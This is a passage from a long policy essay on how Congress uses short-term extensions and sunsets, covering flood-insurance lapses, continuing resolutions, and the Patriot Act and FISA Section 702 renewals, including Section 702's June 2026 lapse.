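The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) administers the National Flood Insurance Program, the main source of flood insurance for American homes, with about 4.5 million policies. Buyers with federally backed mortgages, or mortgages from federally regulated lenders, must have flood insurance if the property is in a mapped high-risk area of a participating community. Private insurance can satisfy this rule, but most buyers use the federal program.

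If the program lapses, FEMA can't sell new policies or renew old ones. It can still pay claims from the money it has, but the amount it can borrow from the Treasury drops from more than $30 billion to $1 billion. A large flood during a lapse could therefore leave policyholders waiting for their money.

Congress passed 34 short-term extensions of the National Flood Insurance Program between the end of September 2017 and December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* (2025). The shortest, in March 2022, moved the deadline by four days. Two more in 2026 brought the total to 36, according to Hemenway's *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December* (2026). The latest ends on 11 December 2026.

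The program lapsed for three days in January 2018, for eight hours that February, and for about 13 hours in March 2024. It lapsed for 43 days from 1 October 2025 during a government shutdown. It probably lapsed again in early 2026, because its authority ran out on 30 January and President Trump didn't sign the next extension until 3 February.

The best-known evidence on home sales comes from June 2010, when buyers and sellers canceled or delayed more than 1,400 closings a day during a lapse of about a month, by one set of estimates. The National Association of Realtors, a trade group, estimated in 2025 that a lapse affects about 1,300 sales a day (Insurance Journal (2025)), but this is not a count of sales that fell through. In the 2025 lapse, some lenders stopped asking for flood insurance, and the Congressional Research Service mentions only early reports of harm to some housing markets,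 such as Florida's. The three lapses of 2018 and 2024 were so short that they probably did little damage.

Congress usually renews the program retroactively after a lapse, as it did in November 2025. This protects people whose policies ran out, but it may also make legislators less worried about the next deadline. The 2025 renewal also did not help buyers whose home purchases had already fallen through in October.

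Flood insurance lapsed in 2025 when the government's funding expired during a dispute between the parties over health insurance subsidies. Troy Carter, a congressman from Louisiana, objected that flood insurance extensions "shouldn't be tied to government funding" (Insurance Business' *Congress renews NFIP, faces reform calls*). In September 2026, Congress again tied the two together by putting the latest extension in the law that funded the government until December.

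For years, insurers and realtors have lobbied for a long renewal of the flood insurance program with reforms, such as better flood maps. A task force that Trump set up also recommended changes to the maps and to how FEMA sets premiums. But Congress can avoid voting on these proposals by extending the program in government funding bills.

### Continuing resolutions

Congress is supposed to pass 12 appropriations bills before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. When it doesn't, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps most agencies funded at about the previous year's level. The current one runs until 11 December 2026. By the end of November, the House had passed three of the 12 bills and the Senate had passed none (IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*).

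The Democrats will control both chambers from January, so many of them have a reason to wait. Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants to extend the resolution into early 2027 to give the new majority more influence. Tom Cole, her outgoing Republican counterpart in the House, wants to pass as many full-year bills as possible before then, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The Democrats may gain less than they hope, because they will still need 60 Senate votes and a Republican president's signature, as Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out.

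Here the parties can agree on who will be stronger in January, whereas in the earlier example both postponed a deal because each was too optimistic. Cole could in principle offer the Democrats most of what they expect to win later, but he would have to persuade his own party to concede it now. Some Democrats also want any new stopgap to restrict funding for the war with Iran, a demand that has made even a short extension harder to pass. In early December, negotiators were discussing an extension until late March (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*).

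Last year's funding level doesn't suit every program, so each resolution contains exemptions called anomalies. For an extension to 31 March, the White House asked for more than $20 billion to keep building submarines and $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). It also asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defense project that has met some resistance in Congress, and for a change to the law on hemp products. Republican senator Tom Cotton warned that the hemp request could threaten the whole bill (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*).

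Some exemptions prevent waste, since a shipyard can't easily stop halfway through a submarine. But they also make delay easier to bear for the agencies and contractors that might otherwise press hardest for a full budget. Because a continuing resolution is a must-pass bill, an administration can also use it to seek money for new projects that would face closer scrutiny in the regular appropriations bills.

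A lapse doesn't reliably end the cycle of short-term extensions either. The 43-day shutdown of 2025 ended with another stopgap for much of the government, and the Democrats didn't win the health subsidies they had demanded. In 2026, the Department of Homeland Security went without regular funding for 76 days. The Democrats then voted for a bill with none of the restrictions on immigration enforcement they had wanted, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*.

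### What short horizons cost

An agency that knows its funding only until December has trouble making commitments that last until June. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* predicts that another continuing resolution would generally stop agencies from starting new programs and could slow hiring and contract awards, and that local governments might have to wait for grants. If Congress then passes a full budget in the spring, agencies will have only a few months left to spend a year's money. These predictions come from a legal guide and are not measurements, but they follow fairly directly from how the resolutions work.

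The FAA's experience offers some evidence. GAO found that budget uncertainty had delayed final investment decisions for parts of NextGen, the modernization of air traffic control. Paul Bradbury, an airport executive, quoted an independent report to Congress, according to which stop-and-start funding makes it "extremely difficult" for the agency to plan. The report's conclusion is plausible, but Bradbury had an interest in steadier funding because airports depend on FAA grants.

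It's harder to say how much of the harm came from the stopgaps themselves. GAO studied them together with the 2011 lapse and the automatic spending cuts of 2013, and its clearest figures concern the cuts. The cuts led the FAA to furlough air traffic controllers, which delayed 7,099 flights in one week of April 2013, and to freeze hiring at its controller academy. Short extensions therefore don't account for all of the harm.

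Private insurers sell and service many of the policies in the government's flood insurance program. The largest of them left in 2011, reportedly because very short renewals and repeated lapses had created too much administrative work. Stopgaps can therefore drive away the companies a program depends on, which would make a later lapse or reform more difficult.

### The case for a stopgap

A stopgap is often better than a bad long renewal. In the worked example of the city and its AI supplier, the supplier could demand terms of 6 because a lapse would cost the city 6. Suppose the city persuades the supplier to extend the old contract, at terms of 2, for three months. If the city rehires enough caseworkers in that time to reduce the cost of a lapse to 3, the supplier can't get more than 3 when the extension ends, whereas a five-year renewal at 6 would have committed the city to those terms for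 the full five years.

Short extensions also keep a power under review, at least formally. Legislators who give up on them and pass a ten-year renewal may not look at the program again until it expires. A stopgap can also impose its own limits. The continuing resolution that expires on 11 December bars the White House budget office from finalizing its proposed changes to the rules for federal financial assistance before that date (Legal 500, *Beyond The Midterms*, 2026).

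An extension helps only if someone uses the extra time. When Congress passes a stopgap, its leaders could state which disagreements remain, who will work on them, and why the new deadline allows enough time. At that deadline, members could check whether anything relevant had changed, such as the terms on offer, the evidence about the program, or the harm a lapse would do. If nothing had, they would have good reason to think Congress was using the extensions to avoid a decision.

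The 23rd aviation extension passes this test because the two chambers had settled their main dispute, needed a couple of weeks to finish the bill, and finished it. The flood insurance extensions mostly fail because their recent deadlines have followed the government's funding calendar rather than a timetable for reforming the program. A continuing resolution to March 2027 would be harder to judge in advance. Voters have just chosen a new Congress, which is a fair reason to wait once, but it won't justify another extension in March if the parties are still having the same argument.

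## Whether renewals widen or narrow the power

A stopgap renewal usually leaves a power unchanged, while a longer one gives the legislature a chance to change it. If the changes always favor the delegate, the renewals form a ratchet. The power widens, or letting it lapse becomes more harmful, and no later renewal reverses this.

The claim that renewals act as a ratchet, widening a power and never narrowing it, fails if a renewal cuts back the power and the cut lasts. A single widening clause does little to support the claim, since a long renewal law will usually have at least one. A renewal that only changes the expiry date is weak evidence either way. Removing the expiry date counts as widening even if the wording of the power stays the same, because the legislature can no longer end the power by doing nothing.

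### Eight renewals

The Patriot Act and Section 702 are a fair test because Congress renewed each several times, under presidents of both parties. *The Virtue of Sunsets?* (Lynch 2017) traces most of the deadlines. Lynch was chief counsel to the House subcommittee that handled these laws, and she dislikes sunsets. This table shows the number of days from the final vote in Congress to the expiry date.

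| Renewal | Days left | Vehicle | Widened | Narrowed | Made permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act, 2006 | Few, after two short extensions | Its own bill and a companion bill | Little | Secrecy rules for some records demands | All but three expiring provisions |
| Patriot Act, 2010 | 3 | One-year extension, after a stopgap in the defense spending bill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Patriot Act, 2011 | Less than 1 | Small-business bill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
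| Patriot Act, 2015 | 2 days late | USA FREEDOM Act | Little | Bulk collection of phone records; outside advisers for the court | Nothing |
| Section 702, 2012 | 3 | Its own bill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Section 702, 2018 | 1, after a short extension | Bill on rapid DNA testing | Little | Search rules; court order for some FBI searches | Nothing |
| Section 702, December 2023 | 17 | Annual defense policy bill | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
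| Section 702, April 2024 | About 0 | Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act | Companies the government can compel; drug trafficking; travel vetting | FBI searches; collection of messages that only mention a target | Nothing |

Four of the eight laws changed little or nothing except the date. The 2006 law fits the idea of a ratchet best. Both chambers had passed renewal bills by July 2005, five months before the deadline. JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006) describes the House version as lifting the sunsets from almost all the controversial provisions and making small amendments to a few. A dispute over national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a court's approval, then delayed the final law. Congress tightened some of the secrecy rules and made all the expiring provisions permanent except three, so most of them no longer needed renewal. The three exceptions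 covered business records (Section 215), wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, and surveillance of "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

The three remaining provisions came up again in 2009, and Congress extended them four times by May 2011 without changing them. The last time, the House voted at 7.56 pm, and the provisions were due to expire at midnight. President Obama was abroad, so he had the bill signed by machine, which had never been done before. House members had to vote on the provisions at least seven times that year. Lynch considers this a waste of time, which seems right, since the votes changed only the expiry dates.

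### How a must-pass bill carries a renewal

In December 2009 and December 2023, Congress extended surveillance powers as part of a military bill. Negotiators from the two chambers agree on the final text of such a bill, and each chamber then votes yes or no on the whole bill, without a separate vote on the extension.

Suppose that 240 of the House's 435 members oppose extending a power. The extension would fail on a separate vote. But if it is attached to the defense bill, and 100 of the 240 would rather accept it than hold up the bill, the bill passes by 295 to 140, and nobody can tell from the result how many members wanted the extension. This is Romer and Rosenthal's take-it-or-leave-it offer with a worse reversion point (the outcome if the offer is rejected), because a vote against the extension is also a vote against the defense bill.

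The 2023 defense bill moved Section 702's deadline from 31 December to 19 April, which let members of Congress avoid choosing between rival bills. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) compares them. One would have extended Section 702 through 2035 without a general warrant requirement. Another would have extended it to September 2027 and, with some exceptions, required a warrant or similar court order to search the collection for Americans' messages.

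The extension, which lasted less than four months, also gave the agencies time to secure about another year of surveillance. According to news reports that the Service cites, the surveillance court approved another year of collection on 5 April 2024. The agencies could have continued under that approval even if Congress had let the section expire two weeks later.

Neither extension widened the wording of a power. These two examples suggest that must-pass bills protect a power from change. That suits a delegate who is happy with the current terms, but it doesn't widen the power with each renewal.

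Congress can also attach a renewal to an unrelated bill that nobody regards as must-pass. To extend the Patriot Act in 2011, the Senate used a small-business bill that had already gone back and forth between the chambers, presumably because this was quicker than starting again. Members were still voting on the renewal itself.

### The end of bulk phone records

Section 215 let the government obtain a court order for business records "relevant" to a national security investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that it needed the whole set to find terrorists' contacts. The records listed who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the program in June 2013, when the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. By then Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times,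 counting stopgaps.

The USA FREEDOM Act, which President Obama signed two days after the three provisions expired, required the government to request records using a specific term, such as a phone number, while the phone companies kept the rest. The surveillance court normally hears only from the government, but that year Congress also had the court's judges choose at least five outsiders who could advise it on new or significant questions of law (Liu, 2023, *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*).

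The strongest evidence against the view that renewals only ever widen a power is that Congress ended a Section 215 program that affected millions of people, and no later renewal brought it back. Section 215 has since expired.

The sunset alone probably wasn't enough to achieve this. Just Security argues that the reform needed both the deadline and Snowden's leaks. The table supports this, since earlier deadlines produced no comparable reform, and the leaks had been public for two years before Congress acted. Even Lynch thinks that without the sunset the argument would have dragged on and Congress might have left the program intact.

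The reversion point also made it easier to refuse a bad renewal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explained that if Section 215 expired, the government would return to an older power over records that "pertain" to a suspected foreign agent or terrorist. The government could also keep using the newer version in investigations that were already open. Before one of the Patriot Act deadlines, an anonymous official had warned that "no one could predict" the consequences of even a temporary lapse, and the Cato Institute ridiculed the warning. By 2015, a member of Congress could see fairly well which powers would remain after a lapse.

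### What the 2024 law changed

Until 2024, the government could order help with Section 702 collection only from phone companies, email and messaging services, firms that store or process data for the public, and other communications providers with access to people's messages. The April 2024 law added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or might be used to carry or store communications. It exempted organizations that serve mainly as hotels or other public accommodations, homes, community facilities, or restaurants and other food businesses.

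Under this wording, a company that maintains the network equipment in an office building could qualify even if it provides no communications service. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the change had "vastly" expanded the program's potential reach. She works at the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits. She was describing whom the government is allowed to compel, and the government may have used the new wording on only a few companies.

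The law also expanded the subjects on which agencies can collect to include the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that the court refused the government's first application to collect on drugs. The court found in February 2025 that the NSA's and CIA's rules for handling Americans' information didn't explicitly include a strict enough standard. The agencies changed the rules, and the court approved the application in April. Goitein adds that the court expected this collection to bring in more of Americans' messages. Congress also allowed officials to search the collection to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

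Most of the new limits apply to the FBI. Its staff now need a written reason and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before they search for information about an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. If the search term identifies a politician or journalist, the FBI's deputy director generally has to approve it. The FBI can no longer run searches solely to find evidence of a crime, except to save lives, prevent serious injury or meet its duties in litigation.

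The 2024 law also banned "abouts" collection, which gathers messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one. According to Liu, court opinions from 2011 found that this collection was bringing in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The NSA stopped it in 2017, and the 2018 renewal let the agency resume only if it first notified Congress, except in emergencies. The ban therefore didn't end any current collection, but it would matter if a future director wanted to resume it.

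Some earlier limits were less durable. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order to read Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations, but Goitein says it never complied. The 2024 law replaced this requirement with the broader ban on searches for evidence of a crime. She says the law also restricted which issues the court's outside advisers may raise and favored former government staff for the role, which partly reverses the 2015 reform.

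Section 702 therefore now lets agencies collect more but puts tighter limits on how the FBI can search what they collect. The number of foreign targets rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025, including a 20 percent rise in the final year. Most of that growth came before the 2024 law, so the earlier wording was already broad enough to allow it. The growth suggests that agencies have come to rely on the section more, which would make a lapse more harmful. As with the Campbell plant, though, heavy use doesn't prove that the section is needed.

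### Counting the FBI's searches

The FBI estimated that it made "fewer than 3,394,053" searches for Americans' data in the year to November 2021. FEDagent's *FBI Use of FISA Database for U.S. Surveillance Drops while CIA’s Rises* puts the 2022 total at over 120,000. ODNI reports 57,094 searches in the year to November 2023, 5,518 in the following year, and 7,413 in the year to November 2025.

The first figure counts every search, while the later ones count each search term once, however often the FBI used it, so they aren't directly comparable. The FBI's total had more than halved by November 2023, five months before Congress passed the new law. The approaching deadline may have contributed, since the FBI was describing its own reforms to Congress that year while asking for renewal. The total fell by another 90 percent in the year the new rules took effect, so the rules probably caused part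 of that drop.

FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA Section 702 were 34 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported the increase, citing an FBI letter to Congress, while the White House was pressing for a renewal without changes.

The official count of FBI searches concerning Americans can be too high or too low. The FBI sometimes runs many searches together as a "batch job", and if one of 50 concerns an American, it counts all 50, which inflates the total. The total can also be too low because each term counts only once, so a hundred searches for the same email address add one.

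A more serious problem, according to Goitein, is that the FBI had another way of searching the collection, which it used to search for information about Americans without getting lawyers' approval or recording the factual basis. The government didn't track or audit these searches, so nobody knows how many there were or how many broke the rules. She accepts that the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general found fewer violations after the 2024 law, but neither could assess searches that the FBI hadn't recorded. The inspector general also warned that it was too soon to assume the problem was over.

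The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search for Americans. They used or approved 3,755 search terms for this in 2023, 7,845 in 2024 and 7,724 in 2025. The FBI can search only the material it receives, which came from about 3 percent of targets in 2025. The FBI probably searches for Americans far less than it did in 2021, but the published figures can't show exactly how much less.

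### Do sunsets make harsh laws easier to pass?

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunsets help to entrench the mistakes they are supposed to correct. After an attack, some legislators who worry that a new security law goes too far insist on an expiry date, then accept a law they might otherwise have resisted. They expect Congress to correct any excesses later, when people are calmer. Berman thinks this expectation relies on false assumptions about how the world will have changed by the deadline, and overlooks how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

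The table can't show whether sunsets win votes for harsh laws, because it starts after Congress passed the original laws. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, doubts that they do. Congress authorized military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks in 2001 and against Iraq in 2002, and neither authorization had an expiry date. He considers both badly drafted and concludes that Congress overreacts to disasters with or without a sunset. He thinks Congress sometimes adds one because it suspects it may be overreacting.

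These examples show that Congress can overreach without a sunset, but not whether sunsets make overreach easier. To settle that, we would need to know how members would have voted on the same bills without expiry dates. The 2024 renewal might be a case of what Berman describes. It lasted two years, compared with almost six for the previous one, and the shorter term may have made it easier for some members to accept the wider definition of a company.

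Her claim that Congress doesn't correct these laws fits the table well up to 2013, when she published it. By then Congress had made most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions permanent and had extended the rest, along with Section 702, almost unchanged. *A Congressional Perspective on the Patriot Act Extenders* (2012) suggests one reason. It argues that sound policy must not ignore how much harm a successful attack would do, and that argument is just as strong at every deadline.

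The later renewals count against her argument, because Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 and restricted searches in 2018 and 2024. Her point about the president still has some support, since the government opposed a general warrant requirement in 2024 and Congress didn't impose one.

Lauenroth uses Section 702 as his main evidence that sunsets work. The 2018 renewal passed by 256 to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate, and the 2024 renewal by 273 to 147 and 60 to 34. All four majorities were below two-thirds, so if Congress had passed the privacy protections as separate bills, it might have lacked the votes to override a veto.

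This assumes that the president would have vetoed the protections, and that the votes measured support for them. But members were voting on a package that also renewed the power. Some probably voted no because they wanted stronger protections, and they might have supported these weaker ones in a separate bill.

Lauenroth's evidence about information is better. While seeking renewal in 2023, the government released an unprecedented number of documents, including court opinions and internal assessments of its searches. He also finds that the legal website Lawfare published 27 articles with "Section 702" in the title that year, compared with five in 2018. More articles don't necessarily lead to better law, but agencies would probably have released less about a power they were sure of keeping. He concedes that leaks and official investigations usually start these debates, but says the deadline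 makes Congress take them more seriously.

Berman's advice to stop relying on sunsets would be stronger if Congress corrected permanent powers as readily as expiring ones. National security letters, for example, weren't due to expire with the three Patriot Act provisions. The Cato Institute reports that the government's own audits found widespread misuse of the letters and that courts held parts of the law unconstitutional. Members proposed reforms in 2009, during the debate over the expiring provisions, but Congress then changed only the expiration date. In 2006, however, Congress had tightened the secrecy rules for the letters while renewing the Patriot Act. A sunset on one power can therefore give Congress an opportunity to fix another, though Congress doesn't always take it.

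## The lapse of FISA Section 702 in June 2026

Congress had always renewed Section 702, sometimes with only hours to spare. The 2024 law set the next deadline at 20 April 2026, and President Trump asked for an 18-month extension without changes. Two years earlier he had posted "KILL FISA", according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026). Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had voted in 2024 to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages, but he too now supported renewal without one.

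### Two stopgaps in April

The House voted in the early hours of 17 April. Speaker Mike Johnson first tried a five-year renewal with some new limits on the FBI's searches, but more than a dozen Republicans blocked it. He then tried the 18-month extension, and about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats to defeat it. The leadership had refused to allow a vote on a warrant requirement, perhaps because the requirement might have passed. A warrant amendment had failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Shortly after 2 am, the House extended the section to 30 April, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026). The Senate agreed by voice vote later that morning.

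On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against. The bill required FBI staff to get a lawyer's approval before searching for an American's information and set prison terms of up to five years for misuse, but it didn't require a warrant. To win over Republican holdouts, Johnson had added a ban on any digital currency issued by the central bank. John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, had already said the Senate wouldn't accept the ban, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The next day the Senate instead passed a second stopgap, which ran to 12 June. The House accepted it by 261 to 111, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

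In return for the second stopgap, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long campaigned for tighter limits on surveillance, secured a request to release a classified opinion. The surveillance court had issued the opinion in March when it approved another year of collection. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to the executive branch asking for its release within 15 days, so that members could read it before they voted again. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes this as a deal that would guarantee release, but the letter only asked for it. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the opinion was still secret in mid-November, two months after a separate legal deadline for declassifying it.

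### How the June extensions failed

In the weeks before the new deadline, negotiators seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate changes. In early June, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance regulator and was known for using that position to attack people the president considered enemies. NPR reports that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the section while he was Trump's choice, because they feared he would use the intelligence for political ends. Changing the bill's wording would have done little to win them over, since they objected to the person who would be in charge of the program.

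On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Every Democrat except John Fetterman voted no, including Mark Warner, who had said the country couldn't go without the section for six months. The following week, the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198. Senate Republicans then asked for unanimous consent to two short extensions, and Wyden objected to both, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026).

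Thune argued that Democrats had no reason to oppose an extension to 19 June, because Pulte wouldn't start work until then (Senate Republican Leader, *Amid an Increasingly Dangerous World*, 2026). He had a point about the risk, but an extension would also have taken pressure off Trump to choose someone else. On 11 June Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, but said Pulte would still do the job "for a short while". Warner wanted a clear guarantee that Pulte would not serve at all, according to California Insider (2026). Members had already left Washington when the section lapsed at the end of 12 June.

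Pulte's appointment only partly explains the lapse. In *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center lists as a myth the claim that the appointment was the only reason. The House vote supports the group's view. Nineteen Republicans voted against the three-week extension, and Locke Step says in the newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that they did so because it had no warrant requirement. If those 19 had voted yes, the extension would have had a majority of 217 to 199 without any more Democrats. Republican leaders lost Democratic votes over Pulte, and they needed those votes because they hadn't reached a deal with their own members.

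The lapse might still have been short. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Senate Democrats thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal until Trump paused Clayton's nomination. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that by Clayton's confirmation hearing on 15 July, members of Congress seemed to be in no hurry. They could wait because the agencies were still collecting intelligence.

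### Why collection continued

Each year, the court must approve a certification that sets out the program's rules. The government then sends each company a directive ordering it to hand over the communications of the agencies' targets.

A transition clause in the *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until its own expiry date, even if Section 702 has lapsed by then. The FISA court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, 34 days before the original deadline, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). The lapse in June 2026 therefore ended the government's power to seek new certifications, but agencies can use the existing ones until about 17 March 2027.

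The clause also keeps the old law's rules in force for this collection, so the court can still supervise it. A company can be sued for improperly disclosing its customers' messages, but the law protects it when it obeys a directive, and the clause extends that protection for as long as the directive lasts. A company that refuses to obey can be fined $250,000 a day or more.

Some senior Democrats doubted this would be enough. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had ever tested the theory. Warner said phone and internet companies had told Congress in 2024 that they wouldn't rely on the court's approval alone. He expected them to stop cooperating if they lost their protection from lawsuits, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the clause explicitly preserves that protection, so a company would need some other reason to refuse.

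A court had also ruled on a very similar clause. Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary law with its own transition clause. Yahoo refused to obey a directive the government had issued under that law, and the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. The law had expired by the time the court ruled in 2008, but the court found that the directive was still valid and that it still had the power to enforce it, and ordered Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the decision without discussing the lower court's power to hear the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

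Himes was therefore right only in that no court had ruled on the 2008 wording. The Brennan Center says Congress strengthened the clause after the Yahoo case, which makes a company less likely to win a challenge. A company could still have gone to court to gain time, and the agencies might have lost some intelligence while they waited for a ruling.

### What officials predicted and what happened

Supporters of renewal often treated two predictions as one. They said that the country would be in danger without the intelligence it gets from Section 702, and that it would lose much or all of it if Congress missed the deadline.

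In April the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) claimed that losing Section 702 "would severely damage national security". Himes said that letting it expire would put Americans "at severe risk". In June Thune warned that the program would shut down just as hundreds of thousands of people were arriving for the soccer World Cup. During the 2024 renewal, Warner had called a lapse an "unspeakable outcome".

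Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting any risk was irresponsible when Congress could eliminate it by passing an extension. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought the risk was limited. She said that companies had to comply and that the court would have only 30 days to decide a challenge. She expected the court to need less time because it had reviewed the statute before.

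Gerstell's argument is sensible if an extension has no downside. But members who wanted a warrant requirement, or a different intelligence director, would have given up most of their bargaining power by agreeing to an extension. Letting the authority lapse will also carry some risk at any future deadline, so a legislator who won't accept any risk can never refuse to renew it.

The best evidence of the lapse's effects comes from Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence by the autumn. According to Banner and Backbone, which cites The Intercept, he testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications the agencies collected. Clayton wanted Congress to renew the section, so he had a strong reason to mention any large loss. His testimony also suggests that no major company had stopped cooperating for long, although he cited the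 risk that one might stop as a reason to renew soon.

The testimony does not rule out a small decline. It also concerns the number of communications, and a few missing ones could matter more than thousands of others. But it fits Goitein's prediction much better than Thune's. The warnings that the program would go dark were doubtful even on the day of the lapse, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody expected an immediate drop in collection.

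### The harder test in March 2027

The lapse is not evidence that the United States can do without Section 702. The program could continue for another nine months after the statute expired, so the agencies never had to work without it.

The lapse shows that Congress can refuse to renew a power that leaders of both parties had called too important to lose. The transition clause made this much easier, because it limited the harm the lapse did in June. Warner called the lapse a high-risk proposition but still voted against taking up the House bill. He might have voted differently if collection had been due to stop that night.

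Once the court's approval runs out, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target under FISA's ordinary procedure. An officer will have to justify each application in a sworn statement and get the attorney general's approval before going to the court. To keep even 1% of their roughly 350,000 targets, the agencies would have to prepare about 3,500 applications, and some of those targets presumably wouldn't count as foreign powers or their agents. The attorney general can approve some surveillance without the court, but mainly of channels that only foreign powers use.

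On 6 June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton of the Senate Intelligence Committee and Chuck Grassley of the Judiciary Committee, tried to prepare for the lapse by writing to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. They urged him to have the agencies identify the targets on whom they might lose intelligence and find other ways of collecting it. They also wanted a draft executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Trump told reporters on 12 June that he was considering an executive order.

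The first two requests resemble PJM's grid studies of power plants due to close. A list of targets the agencies could reach only through Section 702 would be far better evidence than the share of the president's briefing that draws on it, because some of the material in the briefing might be available by other means. But the chairmen wrote only six days before the deadline, and the agencies that would draw up the list want to keep the power. The executive order would be a different kind of preparation. If it let the agencies continue much as before, Congress's refusal to renew would have little effect.

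### The push to renew before the new Congress

Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Himes, a Democratic supporter of Section 702 who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the outgoing Congress to act before then. He expects the new one to pass "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026).

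Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill because the Senate didn't have two weeks to spend on a separate bill. Warner agreed that the renewal would have to go into a larger bill to pass in 2026. The attorney general, the director of the CIA and Clayton asked Congress to act by 9 December. They warned that delay would endanger people in the United States and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

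Supporters of a quick renewal also oppose the warrant requirement that a new Congress might add. Stewart Baker, another former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argues that officials shouldn't need a warrant to look at information the government has already collected lawfully. Opponents reply that the government collected it without a warrant only because it was targeting foreigners, and that a search for an American has a different purpose.

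On 12 November, 27 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill and any other must-pass bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that signed the letter, argued again that if the renewal is in the defense bill, members can't vote on a warrant requirement without putting the whole bill at risk (Guariglia, 2026, *EFF to Congress*). Wyden told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

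Opponents have the better argument about procedure. Members would be voting without a public debate on the court's March opinion, which Wyden and fellow Democratic senator Adam Schiff say deals with how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. The new Congress will also have about ten weeks before the court's approval expires. But supporters have reason to worry that this won't be enough, because Congress had nearly eight weeks between the April and June deadlines and still didn't agree on a long renewal.

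Waiting would probably improve the reformers' bargaining position. Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote, and the agencies will have much more to lose in March than they did in June. Trump could veto a bill with a warrant requirement, but he would risk losing the program. The reformers might not win, though, because Democrats are divided (42 of them voted for the House bill in April) and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

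Congress could instead restore the section for a few months and leave the larger decision to the next Congress. But if the court approved new certifications during those months, the transition clause would keep them in force for up to another year, and the agencies might not face a real cutoff until 2028. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit how long any new approval lasts.

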